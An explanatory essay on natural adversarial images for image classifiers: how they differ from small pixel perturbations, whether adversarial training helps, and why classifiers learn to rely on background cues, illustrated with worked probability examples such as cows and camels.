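# Natural adversarial images and image classifiers' reliance on background

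## What is a natural adversarial image?

A natural adversarial image is an unedited photograph that people label easily but an image classifier gets wrong. An image classifier is a program that names the main object in a picture. Researchers collect these photographs by looking for a classifier's mistakes, and use them to learn what it relies on. The name comes from "adversarial examples", a broader term for inputs that someone chooses or constructs to make a machine-learning model fail.

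In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed classifiers different frames of a swimming American alligator, and the predicted label changed between unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The images had not been altered. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as "fickleness to small scene variations". The classifier may be relying on the background, a shortcut that works on most photographs, but this example alone can't establish that because the water, the light and the animal's posture may all differ between frames.

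### What a classifier outputs

The classifiers in question take in the pixel values of a picture and compute one score for each class on a fixed list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, class $k$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier predicts the class with the largest share, and that share is the softmax confidence.

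These percentages often don't match how likely the classifier is to be right. A well-calibrated classifier would be right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence, but Basart, who co-wrote the alligator paper, notes in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that many commonly used models are uncalibrated by default. Hendrycks and colleagues show a photograph of a candle that a classifier labeled "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face. The shares also add up to one whatever the picture shows, so a plain softmax classifier always names a class, even when the photograph shows something that is not on its list.

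The usual measure of a classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Confidence doesn't affect this measure, so a narrow miss counts the same as a confident error like the jack-o'-lantern.

Most of the classifiers discussed here use the classes of ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, which range from household objects to obscure animals such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog. The two dominant designs are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture in successive layers, so that later layers respond to larger patterns. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Hendrycks and colleagues used to pick their photographs, is a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into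 a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes information between all the patches.

Researchers usually test a classifier on photographs from the same source as its training photographs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) states the assumption behind this practice, which is that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow dates "human-level performance" on several such benchmarks to about 2013, with two caveats. People are not very good at recognizing some of the classes (few can identify a dhole), and benchmark photographs tend to be clean, canonical views, whereas phone users take unusual pictures. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and test data distribution shift. A collection of natural adversarial images is a deliberate distribution shift, assembled from the photographs that classifiers do worst on.

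### Three conditions

A natural adversarial image is an unmodified photograph whose label people agree on and that someone selected because a model fails on it.

The best-known adversarial example, reproduced in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), is an edited photograph of a panda. An attacker adds a small, calculated perturbation to make a model misclassify the photograph, and the model labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The edited picture is still plainly a panda, but the mistake depends on a pattern that no camera would have recorded.

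A harder case from the same post is an adversarial picture of a washer that was printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone. A classifier labels the washer as a safe. The photograph is unedited, but the scene in it was manipulated. Hendrycks and colleagues want images that are "real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring", and they group printed objects that fool classifiers, flat or three-dimensional, with the synthetic attacks. That seems right, because "natural" would exclude very little if it applied only to the photograph and not to what was photographed.

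Agreement on the label matters because we learn little from a classifier's error if the image has no clear right answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) made this a rule of its contest. The contest asked defenders to build models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or nothing, and an attacker could win with a single image that a model confidently got wrong. The organizers ruled out images that were ambiguous or whose content was not obvious.

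One borderline case is a photograph that Goodfellow took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture a single tag, "material". When he blurred the picture, the model recognized it as "still life photography", and he concluded that the bag had been too distracting. His own family could tell that the object was fruit, but they were not sure it was an apple, although that was their top guess. Goodfellow counts the photograph as an adversarial example, but it is doubtful whether it is a natural adversarial image in the strict sense. "Material" is a poor answer, but a classifier that said "pear" would have made a mistake that a person could also make.

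Labels can also cause a reasonable answer to be marked wrong. Basart discusses a picture that contains both a cat and a bird, shown to a classifier that can give only one label per picture. If the official label is "cat", the answer "bird" counts as an error, though an uninformative one. Similarly, if the person who uploaded a photograph of a damselfly tagged it as a dragonfly, a classifier that correctly answers "damselfly" is marked wrong. Human agreement on the label guards against such cases, but people can agree on a wrong answer. Goodfellow notes, about adversarial examples in general, that human labelers may be the best available approximation to the correct answer, but that optical illusions fool them too.

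Selection is the condition that people most easily forget. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) gives a formal definition in which it does not appear. For a classifier $F$, the natural adversarial examples are the set

$$A = \{x \in S \mid O(x) \neq F(x)\},$$

where $S$ contains all naturally occurring images that look realistic to people, $O(x)$ is the true label and $F(x)$ is the predicted one. By this formula every mistake on any real photograph qualifies. Take a classifier with 90% top-1 accuracy and give it a hundred photographs drawn at random: its ten or so misses are all in $A$.

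Those ten misses are ordinary errors from a random sample, so their number estimates how often the classifier errs. Some of them will be flukes, which the same network might get right if it were retrained from a different random start. If someone instead searches a large pool of photographs and keeps only the ones the classifier misses, its accuracy on that collection is zero by construction, which doesn't indicate how often it errs in ordinary use. Researchers can use the collection to test whether classifiers that weren't used in the selection fail on the same photographs, and to study what the photographs have in common. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, their test set of 7,500 such images, for that use.

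Whether a photograph is adversarial therefore depends partly on how it was chosen for a study. The same picture of an alligator can be an ordinary misclassification in one study and a natural adversarial image in another.

### How the term came about

Goodfellow reports that he coined the phrase "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them. That paper was about small perturbations, and the phrase at first referred only to photographs altered in this way. A classifier labels the original photograph correctly but mislabels it after a change too slight to see.

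The word "natural" was introduced three years later, in a sense no longer used. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained networks to detect attributes such as gender or age in photographs of faces. They then took the pictures that the networks got wrong and looked for an imperceptible change that would *correct* the answer. They called a photograph a natural adversarial image if such a change existed. One example is a photograph of a man that the network classifies as a woman until a tiny perturbation corrects the error. Nearly 73% of the misclassified training images were of this kind. These photographs are unmodified, as in the present usage, but they qualify because they lie close to the boundary between two answers. A photograph that a classifier gets wrong by a wide margin, such as the candle, might well not qualify.

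In February 2017 Goodfellow and five co-authors published a much broader definition in the OpenAI post: an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has deliberately devised so that a model will get it wrong. The perturbation is gone from it. Goodfellow later drew out the consequence with the mesh bag: the picture counts because he "went out of my way to find a strange context" that would fool the model. He also pointed out that the definition turns on intent and not on success. If only successful inputs counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and there would be nothing to measure. (A filtered test set gets round this in another way. Success against one fixed model is the entry requirement, and the measurement takes place on all the others.)

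Three months after the OpenAI post, Meng and Chen (2017) used a different definition in *MagNet*. They defined a normal example as one that the physical process behind the task produces with non-negligible probability, and an adversarial example as one that is *not* normal and on which the classifier disagrees with prevailing human judgment. Under that definition, a natural adversarial image is nearly a contradiction. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and observed that recent papers often used the term to mean a restricted perturbation of an input that the model handles correctly. They preferred the broad definition, which requires that an adversary supplied the input, "not that the example itself is somehow special". Their list of things an attacker might be free to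 do includes submitting any input with the required content, such as a picture of any cat, and an unedited photograph would meet that requirement.

Meanwhile "natural" had acquired another sense. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that perturbed images look like nothing a classifier would meet in use, and they set out to produce failures that look like real data. Their tool was a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to turn short lists of random numbers, called codes, into images resembling its training set. They trained a second network, the inverter, to go the other way and find a code for a given image. To attack a classifier $f$ on an image $x$, they start from the code $\mathcal{I}(x)$ that the inverter gives, try out codes in a widening neighborhood around it, turn each into an image with the generator $\mathcal{G}$, and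 keep the nearest code that changes the prediction:

$$z^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - \mathcal{I}(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathcal{G}(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The natural adversarial example is the image $\mathcal{G}(z^*)$. For handwritten digits, these images look like something a person might have written. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a "5" makes one network classify it as a "3".

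Unlike the picture of the alligator, these images are not photographs. The formula also does nothing to keep the true label fixed. It changes the prediction and relies on the step being short to preserve the content. This mostly seems to work for the digits. In a second experiment, on pictures of churches and towers, the changes that turned the prediction from "church" to "tower" included sharpening a roof, narrowing a building and making a tree into a tower. After changes like these, a person might start to agree with the classifier. A deeper problem, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) mentions in passing, is that it is philosophically difficult to say what the real class of a generated image is, because it does not show a real object as a photograph does.

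Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the broad definition of 2017 but searched for real-world images instead of generating new ones or making small changes to existing ones. They liken their examples most closely to those of a hypothetical "adversarial photographer" from earlier discussions, who takes real pictures until one fools the model. Both senses of the term were in use for a while; the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) has a section on the "natural adversarial attack", by which it means the generative method. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the term as real-world examples "without intentional modifications" that fool models, and later papers mostly do the same.

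The 2019 paper also applied the name to a second collection, ImageNet-O. Its pictures show things outside the 1,000 classes, such as verdigris, and a classifier fails when it assigns one of those classes with high confidence anyway. These pictures therefore test whether confidence drops when no correct label is available. From here on, "natural adversarial image" refers only to an image whose correct label is among the classifier's classes.

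"Adversarial" describes how the image was chosen. The adversaries behind ImageNet-A were researchers who sorted through photographs from public websites, many taken by people who only wanted to show a subject such as a dragonfly. Real attackers could use the same photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers can copy a classifier's known natural errors instead of calculating perturbations. Goodfellow describes how this takes little effort, because an attacker can find one input that the system gets wrong and send it every time.

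## How does it differ from a small pixel perturbation?

To make a small pixel perturbation, an attacker changes a photograph by less than a fixed amount. A natural adversarial image must be an existing photograph, used unaltered, so it has no original version and the limit on changes doesn't apply.

### Two searches for an error

Both searches look for an image on which the classifier's loss, the number that training reduces, is high. The loss is usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and 1% gives about 4.6.

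For a photograph $x$, the norm-bounded problem is to choose the change $d$ that solves

$$\max_{d} \; L(x+d,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ lists one change for every color value in the picture, $\lVert d \rVert$ is the size of $d$ under a chosen norm, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes 10,000 values by 0.01 each, the L-infinity norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 1. If the attacker changes a single value by 1, both norms are 1. A small L-infinity limit allows a faint change to the whole picture but no strong change anywhere, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in one spot.

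Attackers usually solve the problem approximately, with gradients. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up. For an L-infinity limit, one step moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

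$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

The operation $\Pi$ clips any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. The full procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it moves up the gradient. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses five steps of size 1 and sets $\varepsilon$ to 4, on the standard pixel scale of 0 to 255.

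Such faint changes work because there are so many of them. A 224 by 224 color picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the score for one class were a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by about 4.7. This multiplies the class's odds against a rival with an unchanged score by about 110. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. Real networks aren't linear, so attackers recompute the gradient after each step.

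Someone looking for a natural adversarial image instead searches a pool of real photographs for one that people label correctly but the classifier doesn't. They don't start with a particular photograph and alter it, so there is no $\varepsilon$. They also don't need gradients, because they can run the classifier on the whole pool and have people check its mistakes.

A search through natural photographs covers much larger distances than a search for a small pixel perturbation. A 224 × 224 RGB image has 150,528 values. If these range from 0 to 1 and the L-infinity limit is 8/255, the largest permitted change has an L2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2. If two unrelated photographs have values with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, the differences between corresponding values have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.354. The L2 distance between the photographs is then about 0.354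 × √150,528 ≈ 137, or about eleven times the largest permitted change.

Classifiers get most ordinary test photographs right, even though these are also about 137 away from a typical training photograph, so distance alone doesn't make a photograph hard to classify. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look to people. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any of these norms. If neighboring pixel values have a correlation of 0.95, the shift moves the picture by about 31 in the L2 norm, well outside the limit of 12.2.

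### Access, transfer and visibility

An attacker who uses unedited photographs needs only the classifier's predictions, whereas one who follows gradients needs the network's weights or many queries to estimate the gradients. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary photographs until the classifier makes a mistake. A ResNet-50 with the 76.7% top-1 accuracy that Xie and colleagues report would make one after about four tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues found real attacks of this sort on "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise in machine learning had fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone.

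An adversarial image transfers when it also fools models that played no part in making or choosing it. If an image transfers, the attacker doesn't need the target model's answers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work by Su and colleagues, who found that most norm-bounded examples made against one model fool only other models of the same family. The photographs in ImageNet-A fooled every family that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. One plausible reason is that a perturbation follows the gradients of a particular network, whereas a photograph is misclassified because of something in the scene, and networks with the same training data may have learned the same mistaken association from it. The selection probably helped too, because the filter removed images that were only narrowly misclassified.

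People usually can't tell that the perturbed panda has been altered, but they can see what is unusual about a natural adversarial image, such as fog or an object in front of the subject. Some defenses look for statistical traces of tampering. This is a reasonable approach against perturbations, although attackers have since broken many of these detectors. It doesn't apply to natural adversarial images because they are unedited photographs.

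For the same reason, a robustness certificate offers little protection against natural images. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given picture within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer. A certificate for one photograph of an alligator, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, doesn't apply to another photograph 137 away. The classifier's answer on the second photograph could also be certifiably stable and wrong, in which case small changes can't correct it. A classifier that answered "cliff" to every picture would be perfectly stable. Evaluators therefore have to count only the pictures on which the answer is both stable and correct, and there are none in a collection that keeps only pictures the classifier being tested got wrong.

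### Are attackers limited to small changes?

Many researchers have justified work on norm-bounded attacks on security grounds. Gilmer and colleagues tested this justification by working out a threat model for each proposed use, stating what the attacker wants, knows and can submit.

Attackers differ in how much freedom they have. The most restricted must start from a given picture and change it in a way nobody could detect. Others may change the picture in any way that preserves its content. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copies, but can crop the video or add a thick border because viewers will tolerate it. Other attackers choose their own starting point. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement, and someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can put anything in front of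 the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which the attacker had to make an undetectable change. Yet well over fifty papers had assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only within a norm limit. The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered so that self-driving cars miss it. But an attacker could simply cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. A safe car has to cope with missing signs in any case, because the wind blows them over.

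Many of the defenses against small changes that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the error rate on unmodified photographs, which made the test set attack easier.

A defense by Madry and colleagues for classifying handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, meaning pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes. People could still read the digits, but the defended network's accuracy fell to zero. Gilmer and colleagues also tried drawing a random line across the image, without using any knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was six. These images were edited, so they aren't natural adversarial images, but the first attack shows that a network can resist small perturbations and still fail completely when an image's background changes.

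Without a norm limit, someone has to decide whether an attack is legitimate. In the bird-or-bicycle contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, human judges decide. The attacker gets the defender's code and trained model and may submit any image, but the attack counts only if all the judges agree on what the image shows. An unedited photograph of a bird and a perturbed one are both valid attacks under these rules. The defender's model must also correctly classify 80% of a private set of clean images, which prevents it from declining to answer every time. The large defender's prize goes to the first model to remain unbroken for 90 days.

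The main drawback of this approach is that it needs human judges, whose time is expensive. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can't turn a panda into a gibbon, so a perturbed image keeps the original's label, and researchers can generate and score millions of them automatically. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues needed graduate students and several months to assemble 7,500 photographs. Gilmer and colleagues accept that automatic labeling makes the norm limit useful for evaluating models, and that basic research on small perturbations can be worthwhile without any security motive. Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. But Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best solutions so far had directly optimized the score on the toy problem and had not seemed to carry over.

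Robustness to small pixel perturbations is hard to measure, even though it is a toy problem. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers test a model against the best attack they have, which can make the model look safer than it is. Stronger attacks later showed that 18 published defenses were weaker than first reported.

In a separate subsection, Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of the argument. In his view, the error rate on ordinary test photographs is a poor measure of security, because an attacker cares about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A gradient attack can find an error near almost any picture, even if such errors make up a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. He would choose a model by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a defended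 model was the better choice only if attackers using the assumed threat model accounted for at least 7.1% of cases. This seems like the right way to decide, but the answer depends on which attacks the estimate includes, and it should include those that use unedited photographs.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Small perturbations and natural adversarial images may both exploit a classifier's reliance on any pattern that helps predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many perturbations work by altering patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. Training on photographs and labels alone doesn't teach a classifier to ignore such patterns. A classifier can likewise learn to rely on snow when identifying a shovel, because snow helps predict the label "shovel" in the training photographs.

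Natural adversarial images and small pixel perturbations involve different kinds of patterns. People can see snow and understand why it often appears with a shovel, even though they don't think it makes something a shovel, but they can't see the patterns in a perturbation. An attacker also couldn't add convincing snow to a picture by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

There is also evidence that a misleading cue can protect against perturbations. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi trained networks on small pictures in ten classes. They first gave most pictures in five of the classes a slight red tint and most pictures in the other five a green one. The tint is a spurious correlation, a statistical link with the label that isn't part of what the label means. The more reliably it predicted the class,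 the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the same link. Some spurious correlations do make a model easier to perturb, but this experiment, which they acknowledge is contrived, shows that others don't.

Geometry may also link small perturbations to ordinary errors. For one synthetic, high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof that even a small rate of ordinary errors implies that most inputs are close to an error. The only way to gain much L2 robustness on that dataset was to make far fewer ordinary errors. If the same were true of photographs, perturbations would mostly move a correctly classified picture to the nearest of the errors that the classifier makes anyway. Nobody had shown this for image datasets when they wrote.

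### Does adversarial training help with natural images?

The main defense against norm-bounded attacks is adversarial training. At each step of training, an attack perturbs the current batch of pictures, and the network then learns to label the perturbed versions correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+d,\, y;\, \theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training data. If the two weaknesses had a common cure, a network trained in this way should do better on ImageNet-A.

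Training a network to resist small pixel perturbations hardly helps it classify natural adversarial images. In the final version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, a loss of about 37 photographs out of 7,500. An earlier version reports a small gain instead. The accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 (a close relative of ResNet-50) rose from 1.31% to 2.69% after training against a ten-step L-infinity attack with limits of up to 8/255. Adding random noise to the training pictures produced more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 2.13%. Adversarial training also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes from 89.2% to 81.9%. I would therefore put little weight on the direction of either result. In both versions, the adversarially trained network still gets more than 97% of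 the ImageNet-A photographs wrong.

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes networks depend more on the background. They compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones, using two network sizes, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and five perturbation limits for each. One of their measures was the background gap, which is the drop in accuracy when an object is placed on a background from a random class instead of one from its own class. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-50 had a gap of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Only five of the ten networks trained against L-infinity attacks had a larger gap, so they showed no clear trend.

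Their theory explains why the norm matters. For a linear model that predicts $Y$ from features $X$ with weights $\theta$, the worst squared error that an attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta,\, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

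Adversarial training penalizes large weights. The penalty uses the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 attack, and the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, for an L-infinity attack. Suppose a background feature always equals the object feature in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or a weight of ½ on each. Splitting the weight reduces its L2 norm from 1 to 0.71, so an L2 attacker can do less damage, and training favors the model that also uses the background. The L1 norm is 1 either way, so training against L-infinity attacks doesn't favor that model unless the background feature varies on a larger scale and so needs a smaller weight. The theory treats object and background as separate inputs, which they aren't in a photograph, but it matches the pattern in the ResNets.

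Results on real photographs are consistent with this. ObjectNet consists of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. They did not show this extra loss on ImageNet-C, whose blur and noise affect object and background alike. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so the background may not account for the whole difference. Reliance on background is also not an obvious explanation for the ImageNet-A results, because the ResNeXt-50 experiment used L-infinity attacks, for which the background gap did not consistently increase.

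AdvProp, a method from Xie and colleagues, also trains on perturbed images, but it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A. The difference is that AdvProp keeps the clean photographs and adds the perturbed versions to them, so the network minimizes the sum of its losses on both. It also gives each kind its own batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread over the current batch of pictures. Xie and colleagues argue that clean and perturbed pictures differ enough that a shared average suits neither. All the other layers learn from both kinds. At test time the network uses only the normalization for clean pictures.

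Xie and colleagues also trained EfficientNet-B7 on the same mixture with shared normalization, and it scored 40.4%. So of the 7 points that AdvProp gained, 2.7 came from adding perturbed pictures and 4.3 from normalizing them separately. The size of the network matters as well:

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (smallest) | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 17.9% | 18.0% |
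| EfficientNet-B5 | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (largest of the four) | 37.7% | 44.7% |

These results are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. A network trained only on strongly perturbed pictures must give up faint patterns that help on clean photographs, so its accuracy on clean photographs falls. AdvProp lets the network keep those patterns and uses weaker attacks (perturbations of at most 4/255 in the main experiments). It helps on ImageNet-A mainly when the network is large, but small networks can still benefit on other kinds of distribution shift. For example, *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp improved a ResNet-50 by 6.0 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions.

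AdvProp's success therefore doesn't show that resistance to perturbations carries over to natural images. Xie and colleagues trained on perturbed images to prevent overfitting and improve accuracy on clean photographs, and they tested the network on ImageNet-A without the normalization it had learned for perturbed images. None of their test sets separates an object from its background, so the gain in accuracy could come from recognizing the object better, relying less on the background, or even using the background more effectively.

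## Why do classifiers learn to rely on background?

Classifiers learn to rely on background because it helps predict the label in their training photographs, and the usual training objective rewards the use of any feature that helps. Many rules for labeling those photographs would give a low loss. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group such rules by how far beyond the training data they keep working.

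### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Most rules a network could implement fail even on the training photographs. Some fit those photographs but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of photographs but fails when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when a cow stands on a beach. Only a few rules also work after such a change, including the intended solution, meaning the rule people had in mind.

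Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small fully connected network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to use location. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

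A test set from the same source can't separate two rules that agree on everything the source produces. For any two rules $f$ and $g$,

$$|\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(g)| \le P\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big),$$

where the probability is over pictures from that source. Shape and location always agree in the stars and moons, so the right-hand side is zero and both rules get the same score. A larger test set would only measure that score more precisely.

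Collecting more training photographs doesn't necessarily help. Cows stand on grass because they graze, so a collection ten times as large will probably contain the same link between cows and grass. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that even very large datasets usually contain many such shortcuts.

### Cows and camels

In real photographs the cues sometimes disagree, and an ordinary test may then favor the shortcut. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. Pasture appears behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, and the remaining animals stand on sand. The visible shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the class, so that a cow's shape, for example, is as reliable on sand as on pasture.

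For a camel-shaped animal on pasture, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{cow}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0475}{0.0475 + 0.0225} \approx 0.68.$$

The best answer is therefore "cow", even though the animal looks like a camel. By symmetry, the best answer for a cow-shaped animal on sand is "camel". When the cues agree there is nothing to decide, so the most accurate rule for these photographs always follows the background. The photographs divide up as follows:

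| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Shape points to the right animal | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Shape points to the wrong animal | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Predicting from the background is correct for every image in the first column, which is 95% of the total, while predicting from the shape is correct for every image in the first row, which is 90%. Anyone comparing the two rules on an ordinary test set would therefore choose the background.

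Now swap the backgrounds completely, so that every cow stands on sand and every camel on pasture. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a test of this kind. The background rule scores 0% on it, and the shape rule still scores 90%. (If 5% of the cows stayed on pasture and 5% of the camels on sand, the background rule would score 5%.)

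The result depends on how clear the shape is. If it is right 99% of the time, the probability that a camel-shaped animal on pasture is a cow falls to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16.$$

The best rule now follows the shape and scores 99% with either set of backgrounds. The background still affects the classifier's confidence, which is 84% for a camel on pasture and over 99.9% for a camel on sand, but it no longer changes the answer. The best rule switches from the background to the shape once the shape is more than 95% reliable, which is the reliability of the background.

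A real collection contains both clear and unclear animals. Suppose each makes up half the photographs, the shape is right in 99% of the clear ones and 90% of the unclear ones, and the classifier can tell the two apart. Its best policy is to follow the shape in the clear photographs and the background in the unclear ones. If all the backgrounds are then swapped, it gets 99% of the clear photographs right and none of the unclear ones, so about 99% of its errors are on unclear animals.

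The photographs that expose such a classifier therefore combine misleading context with evidence about the object that is weak for the classifier, though not necessarily for a person. For example, a person may easily recognize a small camel seen from behind, in which case the photograph could be a natural adversarial image.

### Why prefer the background if the object is enough?

In the first version of the example, the classifier needs the background because the shape is often misleading. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that classifiers also rely on background when the object's shape fully determines the label.

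Classifiers learn to rely on background partly because a training label applies to the whole image. The label "camel" doesn't indicate which pixels show the camel. Many ImageNet photographs come with a box drawn around the object, but standard classifier training doesn't use the boxes. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so training strengthens any feature that raises that probability, whether it responds to the hump or to the sand. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) observe in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between images and labels can improve a model's score if it generalizes to the test set.

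This explanation assumes that the background carries information about the label and that nothing else in training discourages its use. It explains why a classifier may use the background, but not why it would rely on the background over an object that predicts the label perfectly.

#### Simpler features

One possible reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. The boundary needs one piece if one class has low values and the other has high values, and four if the classes alternate across five bands of values.

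The researchers built a dataset in which each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. Separating the classes took one threshold on the simplest feature and four on each of the other 49. To test which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removed its link with the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 others left its predictions unchanged and barely altered its raw scores. The results were similar for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

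The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, even though a network trained only on the vehicle half of the picture got 95.4% right.

Networks can even learn a simple feature instead of more accurate ones. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Small fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. The cow-and-camel calculation can't explain this result, because the networks had learned the less accurate rule when both were available.

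If photographs produce the same effect, it could explain why networks stay confident on natural adversarial images in which the object contradicts the background. The contradiction doesn't affect the scores of a network that ignores the object. It could also explain why different architectures tend to fail on the same photographs, if the same features are simple for all of them.

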